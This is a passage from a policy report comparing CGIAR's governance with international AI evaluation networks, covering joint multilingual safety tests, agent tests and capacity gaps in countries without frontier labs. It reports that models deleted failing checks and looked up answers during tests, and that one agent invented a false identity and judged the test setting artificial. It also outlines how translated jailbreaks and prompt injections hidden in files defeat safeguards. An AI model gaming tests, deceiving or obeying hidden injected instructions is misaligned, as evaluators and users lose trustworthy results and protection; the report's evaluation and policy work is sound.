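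Both sides identify a real danger. A common board gives a large funder fewer people to persuade, but in the 1990s even independent centres competed for grants and adjusted their research to win them. The most important questions are whether the funder attaches its own instructions to its money and whether anyone without money can outvote it, and neither can be answered from the foundation's share of the budget.

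### The June 2026 call to return to productivity

In June 2026 the Food Security Leadership Council and the Crawford Fund, an Australian organisation that promotes agricultural research, declared that many centres had strayed from their core mission. They want every centre to focus on sustainable productivity growth, meaning more output from the same inputs with less harm to health and the environment. Soil and water research would still qualify, but only if it also led to measurable productivity gains.

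In their statement, they ask each donor to give at least 75 per cent of its regular research contribution as general support, either to CGIAR or to a centre. They also propose reducing the central organisation, now based in southern France, to a small team spread among the centres, and reviewing possible mergers. The review would include any centre with a budget below $50 million.

CGIAR's leadership accepts part of this. In the Crawford Fund's *Strengthening international agricultural research for a more food secure world* (2026), the fund's chief executive describes the statement as an expression of confidence in CGIAR. He quotes CGIAR's head, Ismahane Elouafi, who told funders that month that CGIAR must become "smaller in bureaucracy, larger in ambition, and clearer in purpose".

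The funding proposal is the strongest part of the statement because it addresses the cause the 2003 evaluators identified. The plan for the central office is harder to defend. General support for individual centres would free their scientists from many small contracts, but 15 well-funded centres could still duplicate one another's work or neglect a shared need. FSLC expects a change of culture to prevent this and would leave a small central staff to coordinate a few key priorities. CGIAR's record gives little reason to expect centres to cooperate without some control over money.

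The statement also asserts, without giving measurements, that the centres' newer activities have had limited impact. The authors may be right, but they lead organisations in the United States and Australia, both donor countries, and are proposing what research for other countries should aim at.

### How much say recipient countries have had

Developing countries have gained membership in CGIAR faster than influence over it. Nigeria and Saudi Arabia were the first to join, in 1975, and by 2003 developing and former communist countries made up 24 of the 62 members. But only members that had paid their full annual dues of $500,000 could sit on the new Executive Council, and just nine of the 22 developing-country members at the time qualified. Those who got a seat had no duty to consult the countries they were supposed to represent.

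CGIAR's accounts also understated what these countries gave, because they left out land, buildings, plant material and scientists' time. Researchers in larger countries told the World Bank's evaluators that the centres did not treat them as equal partners, even though some of their national systems had become more capable than CGIAR. Those in smaller countries complained that training had not kept up with their needs.

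Before the mid-1990s, developing countries also had influence through the Technical Advisory Committee, because half its members came from those countries. The founders had placed the committee at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization partly to give developing countries a voice to balance the donors'. A seat did not depend on paying dues. When donors' money began to outweigh the committee's advice, poorer countries lost some of that influence.

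The evaluators' survey suggests that national researchers understood this. Of those who replied, 83 per cent wanted the new Science Council to lead in setting priorities, compared with 56 per cent of respondents from rich member countries and half of the centre directors. The groups were small, so the exact figures mean little, but it makes sense that countries with the least money would prefer scientists to decide.

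The funders' council created in 2016 reserves five of its 20 voting seats for developing countries. This is a firmer right than they had before, but the council can direct only the money that passes through it. A country may help approve the common programme while most of the funding goes to projects on which it has no vote. An AI testing network would have the same weakness if it gave countries without frontier labs half the seats on its board but let donors pay for tests directly. Those countries would have more influence with fewer seats if a scientific committee controlled a fixed share of all the money.

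## The government network for AI evaluation and its joint tests

The governments that test AI together through the network NAAIMES have no common fund, so they have avoided the argument over who should control the money, which CGIAR's members had for decades. NAAIMES began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies how to test them. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

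Kenya is the network's only African member and its only member that is not a high-income economy. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised to engage countries "at all levels of development" and to share information and technical tools with them. The network had gained no new members by July 2026.

The United States chaired the network first. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name and Britain became coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) announced. The network published a list of agreed testing principles in February 2026 and its first full guide in July, about 20 months after the network launched.

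### Pledges but no common fund

Governments and private funders pledged more than $11 million when the network began. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute, listed the pledges in its 2024 fact sheet on the launch.

| Funder | Pledge, $ million | Period |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 7.2 | 1.8 a year for four years |
| USAID | 3.8 | One fiscal year |
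| Knight Foundation | 3.0 | Not stated |
| Australia's national science agency | 1.4 | Each year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | 1.0 | Not stated |
| Omidyar Network | 0.25 | 2025 |

The announced total is correct only if it includes just one year of South Korea's four-year pledge. Including all four years brings it to $16.7 million. The money was mainly for research on synthetic content (images, sound and text made by AI), not for joint testing. Each funder kept control of its own share. At CGIAR this would count as bilateral funding guided by a shared research agenda.

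USAID's pledge was the most relevant to countries without frontier labs, because it also covered training and the safe use of AI in the agency's partner countries. USAID was dismantled the following year, so it probably did not spend the full amount. South Korea and Australia had pledged to spend through their own national programmes, so their research could go ahead without the network. When members announced the network's new name, its principles and its guide, they did not report what any of the money had achieved.

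The network also appears to have no staff or secretariat of its own. Shortly before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described it as a gathering of separate bodies and not yet a body itself. The paper proposed a small secretariat and a joint fund, partly to help members that could not afford to take part in working groups. The founding statement provides for neither, and Britain coordinates the network through its own officials.

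This is close to a rotating secretariat, one of three models in *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website that draws on work by The Future Society, a research organisation. Rotation spreads influence, but priorities can shift and knowledge can get lost at each handover. A permanent office in one country would be steadier, though other members might suspect bias. An intergovernmental host such as the OECD could collect contributions in proportion to national income, but it might act slowly and find it harder to work with AI companies. So far the network has had the drawbacks of rotation, changing its leader, name and stated focus within 13 months of its launch.

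### Three institutes test the same model

In the network's pilot, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They wanted to see whether they would get the same results, so they used public benchmarks that they knew were probably too easy.

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, a paper by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that three countries got different scores when they tested the same model on a set of school arithmetic problems. Singapore measured 89.9 per cent accuracy, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. All three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When they compared code and transcripts, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different rules for extracting the final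 answer from the model's text. A program that expects a number at the end, for example, may mark a correct answer wrong if the model adds another sentence. Correcting for these differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2 per cent.

On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 in Britain's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States'. This time the difference came from choices about method. The Americans had spent longer improving the prompt, given the model more detailed instructions and told it to reason step by step. A government that compared one model's score from Britain with another's from the United States could mistake a difference in prompting for a difference between the models.

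The United States also tested the model in 14 languages, and it did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The US testers wrote the worked examples in English for every language, which may explain part of the gap.

### Chatbot safeguards in ten languages

Kenya's first documented role was in the next test, which examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Members presented early results in Paris in February 2025 and released the full report in June. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account. The test covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

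The testers took 699 English prompts from three existing sets. Some asked for help with violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of privacy or theft of intellectual property. Others were "jailbreaks", written to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts in total, but only part of the set for some languages. Singapore ran every prompt through both models, and a third model marked the answers. Speakers of each language at the members' institutes then marked the answers again, and the published results use their marks.

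On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The testers named the models but did not disclose which one got which score, so no government could use the results to choose between them. Other languages were usually slightly behind English, and all stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half. The gap between the two models in Kiswahili reached 31 percentage points in one category, so the choice of model could matter more to a Kenyan user than the choice of language.

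English was not always the safest language. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best other language, one by about 8 per cent and the other by about 14 per cent.

The automated marker disagreed with the human markers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of Telugu, 10.6 per cent of Mandarin, 8.9 per cent of Farsi, 8.3 per cent of French and 6.7 per cent of Korean. For the other four languages, including Kiswahili, the rate was no more than 5 per cent. They usually disagreed because the model had opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained what the sample would need and recommended legal advice. The automated marker passed the answer because of the warning, while the human marker failed it because the detail would help someone carry out the test.

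Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that machine translation kept mixing in Mandarin. Some prompts were also meaningless however accurately they were translated, because the institute judged answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

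Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. Most languages had few markers, and the results come from a single run in each language.

### Agents, fraud and leaked data

By July 2025 the network had moved on to testing agents, which are AI models connected to tools such as email or a web browser so that they can carry out tasks. It published the first report on that test for a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and another on hacking, led by Britain.

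For the first strand, members adapted 156 tasks and 132 tools and translated them from English into eight other languages, including Kiswahili and Hindi. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. The tools were simulations, so no real money moved if an agent agreed to send stolen funds.

Some tasks were plainly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the user asked for something harmless, such as a summary of a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. To pass, the agent had to do the harmless task and ignore the hidden instruction. A few requests were careless, such as one to post a batch of messages that included a password. The agent was supposed to leave the password out or ask the user what to do.

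Singapore ran two models as agents. The larger, closed model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46 per cent. The smaller, open-weight model passed between 14 and 35 per cent and averaged 23 per cent. These rates are far below those in the chatbot test, but not every failure involved harm. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task and, in some cases, if it could not complete one. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks ended in such breakdowns. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, so a more capable agent could score higher without being more careful.

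The sample was also small, at 156 tasks, so a 46 per cent pass rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Few of the differences between individual languages are therefore very reliable, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent ranking of languages. The larger model did best in English, but the smaller one did not.

Automated marking was much less reliable than it had been for chatbots. One marking model's results differed from those of human markers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41 per cent. The models usually erred by passing agents that should have failed. When an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed it for having started, but a marking model might pass it because the agent had not finished the task. In one case, a marking model's output described the agent beginning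 the task but still classed the response as an "outright refusal". If a marking model wrongly passes 30 tasks in every 100, an agent with a true pass rate of 46 per cent will appear to pass 76 per cent.

Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had been among the four most reliable languages in the chatbot test, so a country that has checked an automated marker on one kind of test cannot assume it will work on another. The humans also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

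Some agents also identified the setting as artificial. One made up a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, then advised the user to treat "such simulations" responsibly. Testers counted at least seven cases of this kind in English. An agent that treats the setting as artificial may behave worse or better than it would in real use, so the test could overstate or understate the risk.

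### What the hacking tests showed about cost

For the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models on security puzzles that require finding a hidden piece of text. The stronger model solved about 68 per cent of an easier set of 79 puzzles and about 10 per cent of a harder set of 40. The weaker model solved about 57 per cent of the easier set and about 8 per cent of the harder one.

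The testers then changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the score. Ten attempts at each puzzle gave hardly more certainty than five. The models also gained almost nothing from a budget above one million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), although the testers had allowed 2.5 million. Another evaluator could have tested the same models for much less money and reached similar conclusions. A poorer institute can use findings like these without repeating the work.

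Faults in the test itself were a larger problem. The instructions for one puzzle named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another puzzle every time, probably because the test computer could not download a required file. Signs of technical faults like these appeared in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. Some of those puzzles were still solvable, but Seah and colleagues warn that the scores may be too low. A government relying on such scores might underestimate how dangerous a model is.

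### Who ran the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in all three tests, based on the tests' published reports.

| Member | Tests with a recorded role | Tests led | Tests in which it ran models | Tests in which it led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
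| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's part grew from translating and marking answers to writing new tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks on its own platform and supplied the marking guide. Adan and colleagues call this a gap in control that more resources on the same terms would not close. They want every participant to have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of a test, including its scoring, and be free to publish separately and reuse what it helped build.

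Canada did not run models either, which weakens the idea that wealth alone explains who did. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that both countries may have chosen to specialise, and that the reports may leave out some of the participants' work. Letting one institute run everything also makes technical sense, because the pilot had shown how easily three competent teams could get different scores from the same model.

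The drawback is that Kenya has not had the practice it would need to repeat the test on a newer model. By contrast, each member of INGER, the rice network, grew the trials in its own fields. A sensible compromise would be for the lead institute to produce the official results and every other member to rerun a sample on its own equipment. The extra runs would train staff and expose errors in the setup. Members could rerun the chatbot test without a developer's permission, since both models were open-weight and Singapore put the test data online. None of the three tests covered a model before its release.

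Adan and colleagues found no further joint test by the whole network up to October 2026. Smaller groups have continued to test jointly, and Singapore's AI safety institute has published a joint study with South Korea on agents that leak data.

### Advice for outside evaluators

The network has since put more of its effort into guidance. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out the principles that members had agreed by February 2026. Evaluators should set clear aims, report their methods in full, state how uncertain the results are, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, and consider other languages and cultures. Members had not agreed on what to prioritise when money is short, or on how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it.

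The July guide turns the principles into instructions for evaluators who are independent of the developer. NAAIMES advises these evaluators to split the questions into separate groups to avoid fitting the setup too closely to the test. Two to five questions are for early experiments, 70 to 80 per cent are for adjusting the setup, and 20 to 30 per cent stay unseen until the final run.

This is sound, but it works less well for small tests. If an evaluator keeps a quarter of a 200-question benchmark for the final run, that run has only 50 questions, and a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The guide says that the percentages are only a starting point and that the number of questions in each group matters more. An evaluator with a short test in a language such as Kiswahili would do better to make fewer adjustments and save more questions for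 the final run.

NAAIMES also recommends running small trials before a full test, keeping complete records of the model's answers and the marker's decisions, and searching those records for cheating. Models have looked up answers online and deleted the checks they were failing. Evaluators should compare some early results with published scores too, because companies hosting the same model may set it up differently, and one version may perform worse. This check takes little effort, and it matters most to a country that rents all its access through foreign hosts.

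UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises separate advice for evaluators with few resources, published by France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. The institute advises them to establish first who will use the result, what decision it will inform and which findings would change that decision. They should then begin with a light test, go further only if they find something, and state the limits of what they did.

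Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a chatbot gives safe advice in a local language, and starts by asking it 50 questions. If 15 answers are dangerous, the ministry can reject the product without paying for a larger study. If none are, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 6 per cent, which may be far too high for a service with a million users. Light testing can therefore justify rejecting a system but is a poor basis for approving one. An evaluator who follows the French advice and stops after a clean result could miss rare but serious failures, so the ministry should decide in advance how rare a failure must be to be acceptable.

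### Whether joint guidance can keep up

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it puts this time at about an hour in March 2025 and as much as 27 hours for the latest public models. The newer figure comes from a different and harder set of tasks, so the increase is not exactly 27-fold. Even if the latest models reached only ten hours on the old tasks, that would be a tenfold improvement in about the time the network took to produce its first guide.

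Much of the guide will still apply when models can work for a month, because evaluators will still need a clear question and unseen test items. Findings about particular settings go out of date much faster. In July 2025, the network's testers saw almost no benefit from giving hacking agents more than a million tokens. In the guide, published a year later, NAAIMES refers evaluators to British work that found higher success rates with larger token budgets.

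The more serious delay is that the guide does not yet cover agents. It refers readers to documents by NIST, METR and others, although the network had tested agents a year earlier and learned a good deal about how such tests go wrong. Members have said they will give agents particular attention in their next guidance. Until then, new evaluators have the network's agreed advice on marking a model's answers to questions, but not on testing a system that sends emails and spends money.

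Twenty months is reasonable for ten governments with no shared staff, but the tests went much faster. The pilot took about two months, and the network published two larger tests by the following July. A joint body could revise a general guide every few years and release short notes on method within weeks of each test. The notes would need people whose main job is to write them, which is difficult when every contributor works for a national institute with other priorities.

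### National interests in a technical network

The members describe their shared work as measurement science, but they also have national aims. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST writes that the American institute "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The institute wants testing practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Britain's announcement of the network's new name is milder but also goes beyond safety, presenting trust in AI as a way to get more people and businesses to use it.

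Every government joins international bodies partly for its own benefit, and that doesn't make the technical advice wrong. The rule about unseen questions is equally good for Kenya and the United States. NIST also wants high scientific standards, which would help everyone. National aims are more likely to affect which risks the network studies and whose documents it starts from. The July guide builds mainly on NIST's draft guidance and refers readers to it throughout, and the software it recommends comes from Britain and Singapore.

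Those three countries did much of the work, so their influence is partly earned. Their influence also fits Blomquist and colleagues' concern that a powerful country may supply a public good in a form that suits itself. CGIAR's poorer members could at least rely for a time on a scientific committee to balance the donors. NAAIMES has published no equivalent arrangement, and a member that wants a different priority must find the staff and computing power itself or persuade a richer member to provide them. Kenya got fraud tasks into the agent test this way, but Singapore still had to run them.

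## Countries without frontier labs: what they need and what they have built

Kenya has helped to write and mark NAAIMES's joint tests, although there is no record of it running a model. Most countries without frontier labs do not belong to the network. Their governments need to know how foreign models behave in local languages and uses, and whether to buy or permit a particular system. They also need warning when a new model makes it much easier to cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack on a bank or power grid.

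| Need | What the country has to supply | What a shared body can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in local languages and uses | Native speakers, local cases, knowledge of law and custom | Software, marking guides, repeat runs |
| Advice on buying or permitting a system | Tests of the actual product, a limit on acceptable errors, the decision | Results for the underlying model |
| Warning of severe risks | People who can act on a warning | Nearly all of the testing |

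Testing a model in a local language requires local people at almost every stage. Native speakers write or correct the prompts, and someone who knows the country's laws and customs decides which answers are harmful. A shared body can save them much of the engineering, since free software already exists for sending thousands of prompts to a model and collecting the answers.

Decisions on what to buy are also mostly national, because a ministry buys a product, which adds instructions, filters and sometimes extra training to a model. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026), Dias warns that testing the model alone misses the risks these additions bring. Dias interviewed 20 people who test AI in Africa, Latin America and East and South-East Asia for the study, which was written for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies, researchers and campaigners. The acceptable error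 rate also depends on the use, and a shared body cannot decide how many errors a country's patients should tolerate. A clinic may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one sick patient, while a shop's chatbot can make mistakes that do little harm.

The case for a shared body is clearest for severe risks. A model's ability to find flaws in common banking software hardly varies from country to country, so one good test can serve everyone who runs that software. The test needs hacking specialists, a lot of computing power and often the developer's cooperation, and few governments have all of these. But an early warning only helps if someone at the central bank can understand a technical alert and fix the software.

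### What English tests miss

A model can do well on safety tests in English and very badly in other languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful English requests with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in English and 53 per cent in Zulu. An attacker who could try Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani would have succeeded with 79 per cent.

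*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined both users who encounter weaker safeguards in some languages by accident and those who exploit them. Native speakers translated 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. When the prompts made no attempt to trick the models, unsafe answers were about three times as likely in languages with little online text, such as Bengali and Swahili, as in languages with a lot, such as Chinese and Italian.

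Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model fails in Zulu. The network's chatbot test in early 2025 found much smaller gaps, though with different models and mostly in languages with plenty of training text. The older studies do establish that an English score would not have revealed the problem. Many languages still have few tests or none. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which builds language resources for AI, works on 50 of them, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

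A chatbot can translate a phrase correctly and still misunderstand it. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a local phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking, which translates literally as "thrown away water". A chatbot that relies on the literal meaning could miss an emergency, and an English test of the same chatbot would not include the phrase.

English tests can also leave out whole categories of harm. BBQ, a set of questions for measuring bias, covers age, disability, race, religion and several other characteristics but not caste. To adapt it for India, evaluators reviewed the question templates by hand, asked people to check their relevance and translated them into seven languages. They then checked the translations and devised new scoring measures before testing any models. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil society group, brought together social workers,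 journalists and people affected by abuse to write roughly 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate speech and sex crimes. This work is slow, but it depends much more on local knowledge than on computing power.

### What developing countries lack

Computing power is scarce too. According to a study Dias cites, the United States has 75 per cent of the world's clusters of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and China has 15 per cent. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI. Renting GPUs from Google costs from about $500 a month for the weakest to $64,000 for the most powerful.

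Running HELM, Stanford University's large set of benchmarks, on 30 models cost $38,001 in access fees for the closed models and took 19,500 GPU-hours for the open ones. Those GPU-hours amount to more than two years on a single GPU, or a little over three months on eight. A ministry choosing between three chatbots could manage with far less, but the cost becomes a serious obstacle for a government that wants to test every major model, and for universities and campaign groups with almost no budget.

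India initially allocated about $2 million to AI trust and safety, and Brazil about $7 million. In 2025 the American safety institute received $82 million, the British one $65 million, the EU's $51 million and Canada's $36.5 million. The categories may not match exactly, but India, with about twenty times Britain's population, set aside about a thirtieth as much money. Trained people are also hard to keep, because they can earn more abroad.

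Certification bodies, which formally confirm that a product or a professional meets set requirements, lack the staff and money to take on AI in many developing countries. The relevant standards are also new and poorly understood. Dias suggests that countries unable to test models thoroughly could begin by checking how organisations manage AI, which the standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers. This is a cheap start, but a company with excellent procedures on paper could still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in Hausa.

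Privacy law can make testing more expensive. To assess AI safety legally, AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, resorted to blockchain cryptography and federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on local devices. Dias thinks anonymising the data could have protected people equally well at a fraction of the cost. In such cases, a government could help testers by changing a rule, without new funding.

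Demand for testing is also weak. One interviewee told Dias that the companies in developing countries that test their AI mostly have international clients and are responding to foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. Their tests are therefore likely to reflect European concerns. A government could set its own testing requirements, but the EU's rules drew threats of tariffs, and a country that depends on foreign aid could not easily withstand such threats.

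### Who represents Kenya

Philip Thigo, a diplomat, has been Kenya's public face in NAAIMES. President William Ruto appointed him special envoy on technology in March 2024, according to Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*. Thigo represented Kenya at the network's first meeting that November, Kenya News Agency reported in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

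It is much less clear who does Kenya's technical work. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* includes Kenya in a survey of existing and planned safety institutes, but Kenya does not seem to have published a staff list or a budget for its part in the network. Its known contributions are translating and marking Kiswahili answers and writing the ten fraud tasks for the agent test. A handful of people could have done this, and they may well have had other jobs.

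International Science Council (2026) reports that foreign grants and multinational companies provide most of Kenya's AI research funding. If the testing work depends on similar sources, it could end if a donor changed plans, and a company might be paying for research into products like its own.

National policy is also unfinished or only recently settled. A government committee aimed to complete an AI policy by June 2026, according to iAfrica. The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* covered a meeting on AI risks where an official from the ICT Security Directorate represented the government and Daystar University was among the participants. That directorate would be well suited to receive warnings about cyberattacks. Advice on a health or school chatbot would need people from other ministries. An envoy is well placed to bring them together but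 cannot test the chatbot for them.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has 11 members, has created a formal regional body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network. Its founding declaration dates from a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). In January 2026 the Malaysian government announced that the region's digital ministers had endorsed the declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, 2026). The plan for the network also included a governing council of senior officials, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council.

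The network's tasks include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting national and regional safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. None of these tasks commits it to testing AI models. The declaration left ministers to work out a "sustainable funding model". More than a year later, the network does not seem to have announced a budget or a joint test.

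ASEAN governments have been discussing AI safety with outside powers. At a summit in Manila in November 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a digital package with ASEAN that included work on AI safety standards. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) noted that he gave little detail about funding. On the same day, The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reported that Malaysia, the network's host, wanted to work more closely with China on AI safeguards. A secretariat without a secure income would find it hard to refuse either partner. It could then end up in the same position as CIMMYT in Mexico, where American funding returned partly to keep China out.

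The region does have Singapore, which took a leading part in all three of NAAIMES's joint tests. A Singaporean programme also built SEA-HELM, a benchmark for several South-East Asian languages. In September 2026 its foreign minister argued for common testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Singapore could give the ASEAN network working methods almost at once. But if Singapore also ran every test, its neighbours would be in the same position towards it as Kenya is now.

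### The Global South network

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Its members are civil society and research organisations, not governments. Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists fifteen:

- The founding partners are Digital Futures Lab, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio, International Innovation Corps and the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.
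- The others are AI Commons, Cognizant AI Lab, the Collective Intelligence Project, Derechos Digitales, GxD Hub, Karya, Khazanah Research Institute, the Masakhane hub, roost and the University of Pretoria's AI Initiative.

The report describes them as coming from Africa, India and Latin America, although Cognizant is an American technology company. India's government supported the network's creation, and speakers from Microsoft and the Gates Foundation took part in the launch. This political and professional support doesn't show who funds the network's work. The Canadian and British governments fund the Global Center's other safety project, an African hub that it leads with the University of Cape Town.

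Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued at the launch that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Civil society groups can meanwhile find harms that laboratory tests miss, because they work close to the people who use the systems. She announced five projects on multilingual benchmarks, harms to women, government purchasing, evaluation methods and health information systems. The purchasing project is the most likely to change what governments do, because a buyer can demand safety tests in a contract without waiting for a new law.

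By May 2026 the network had produced only documents and plans. According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), it had asked the UN to support independent evaluation and local safety infrastructure, and had announced a *Global South AI Safety Report*, due before a summit in Switzerland in 2027. Three months is too short to judge a research programme. The network also has competition. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of the Madras centre pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at once, and asked them to coordinate.

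### Where the national partner is missing

The national agricultural bodies that spread CGIAR's varieties had the skill to run trials, and their governments gave them a part in deciding which varieties farmers could buy. A bad field result could therefore stop a release. In AI, the skill to run tests and a say in what gets released are rarely found together.

Kenya's envoy has access to ministers but no testing institute of known size. The ASEAN network has its members' political approval but mainly coordinates. The Global South network has researchers who know local conditions, but no government has to follow their advice. A health ministry in any of these places could receive an excellent shared test and have nobody responsible for running it on a chatbot the ministry is about to buy.

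Where national crop research was weak, donors asked the international centres to do local work, but much of Africa still gained less from the new varieties than Asia did. A ministry that cannot test an AI product would probably have to rely first on the vendor's results, which may cover only English and the model on its own rather than the full product. A foreign institute would be more independent, but it would have little reason to study a benefits office in Lilongwe.

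The local partner can be small. Rice programmes with no facilities for crossing plants have released good varieties from INGER's trials, because they could grow the lines and recognise a useful one. An AI equivalent would be a few people who can run existing tests, add local cases and explain the results to a minister. They would need more training than the two-day and four-day courses that AI Safety Asia, a training organisation, has given Indonesian officials. Courses of that length can teach officials what to ask an evaluator, but not how to do the evaluator's job.

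### National institutes or a shared one

One view is that countries without frontier labs should build their own institutions before paying for international ones. Dias mostly recommends this approach, starting with a national assessment of AI risks, followed by training, computing power and national rules, with international cooperation in support. National staff answer to their own government and learn by doing the tests. They can also tell when a shared body has neglected their country's problems, which matters because CGIAR's poorer members had little control over where most of the money went.

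One objection is that small countries cannot staff a complete institute, which needs machine-learning engineers, statisticians, security specialists, lawyers and people who know medicine or banking. The poorest governments also have hunger and armed conflict to deal with. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led campaign group, has therefore proposed regional safety institutes, and CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, has published a call for a public computing facility open to researchers from developing countries.

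If thirty countries each wanted an institute of 25 people, they would need 750 specialists. If each kept four people for language tests and purchasing advice, and all thirty shared a team of 60 for severe risks and common software, they would need 180. These numbers are invented, but sharing a team does reduce the number of staff needed wherever thirty teams would otherwise repeat the same work. The reduction would be much smaller for language tests, because answers in Khmer and Wolof need different people to mark them.

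This sum leaves out the risk that a regional centre paying international salaries could hire away the four evaluators a country has just trained, leaving its ministry with nobody to read the centre's reports. Secondments would reduce that risk if staff spent a year or two at the centre and then returned to a guaranteed job.

A country should therefore fill its first few national posts before contributing to a shared institute, since without them it can hardly use what the institute produces. After that, a share of a joint team is usually better value than another hacking specialist at home. Some very small or poor states may not be able to fill even four posts. They could start with one person in the office that approves government purchases, and share language testing with neighbours. Kenya and Tanzania, for instance, could use many of the same Kiswahili prompts, although each would still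 have to check them against its own laws.

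## Access to the models that need testing

When members of the rice testing network withheld their breeding lines, IRRI could fill the trials with its own. An AI testing body would have no models of its own, so a few companies, most of them American, would decide whether, when and how closely it could test the most capable ones.

### What each level of access reveals

Access can mean anything from an ordinary subscription to a desk in the company's office.

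| Access | What a tester can find | What the tester may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the system people actually use behaves | Whether the model or a filter caused a result |
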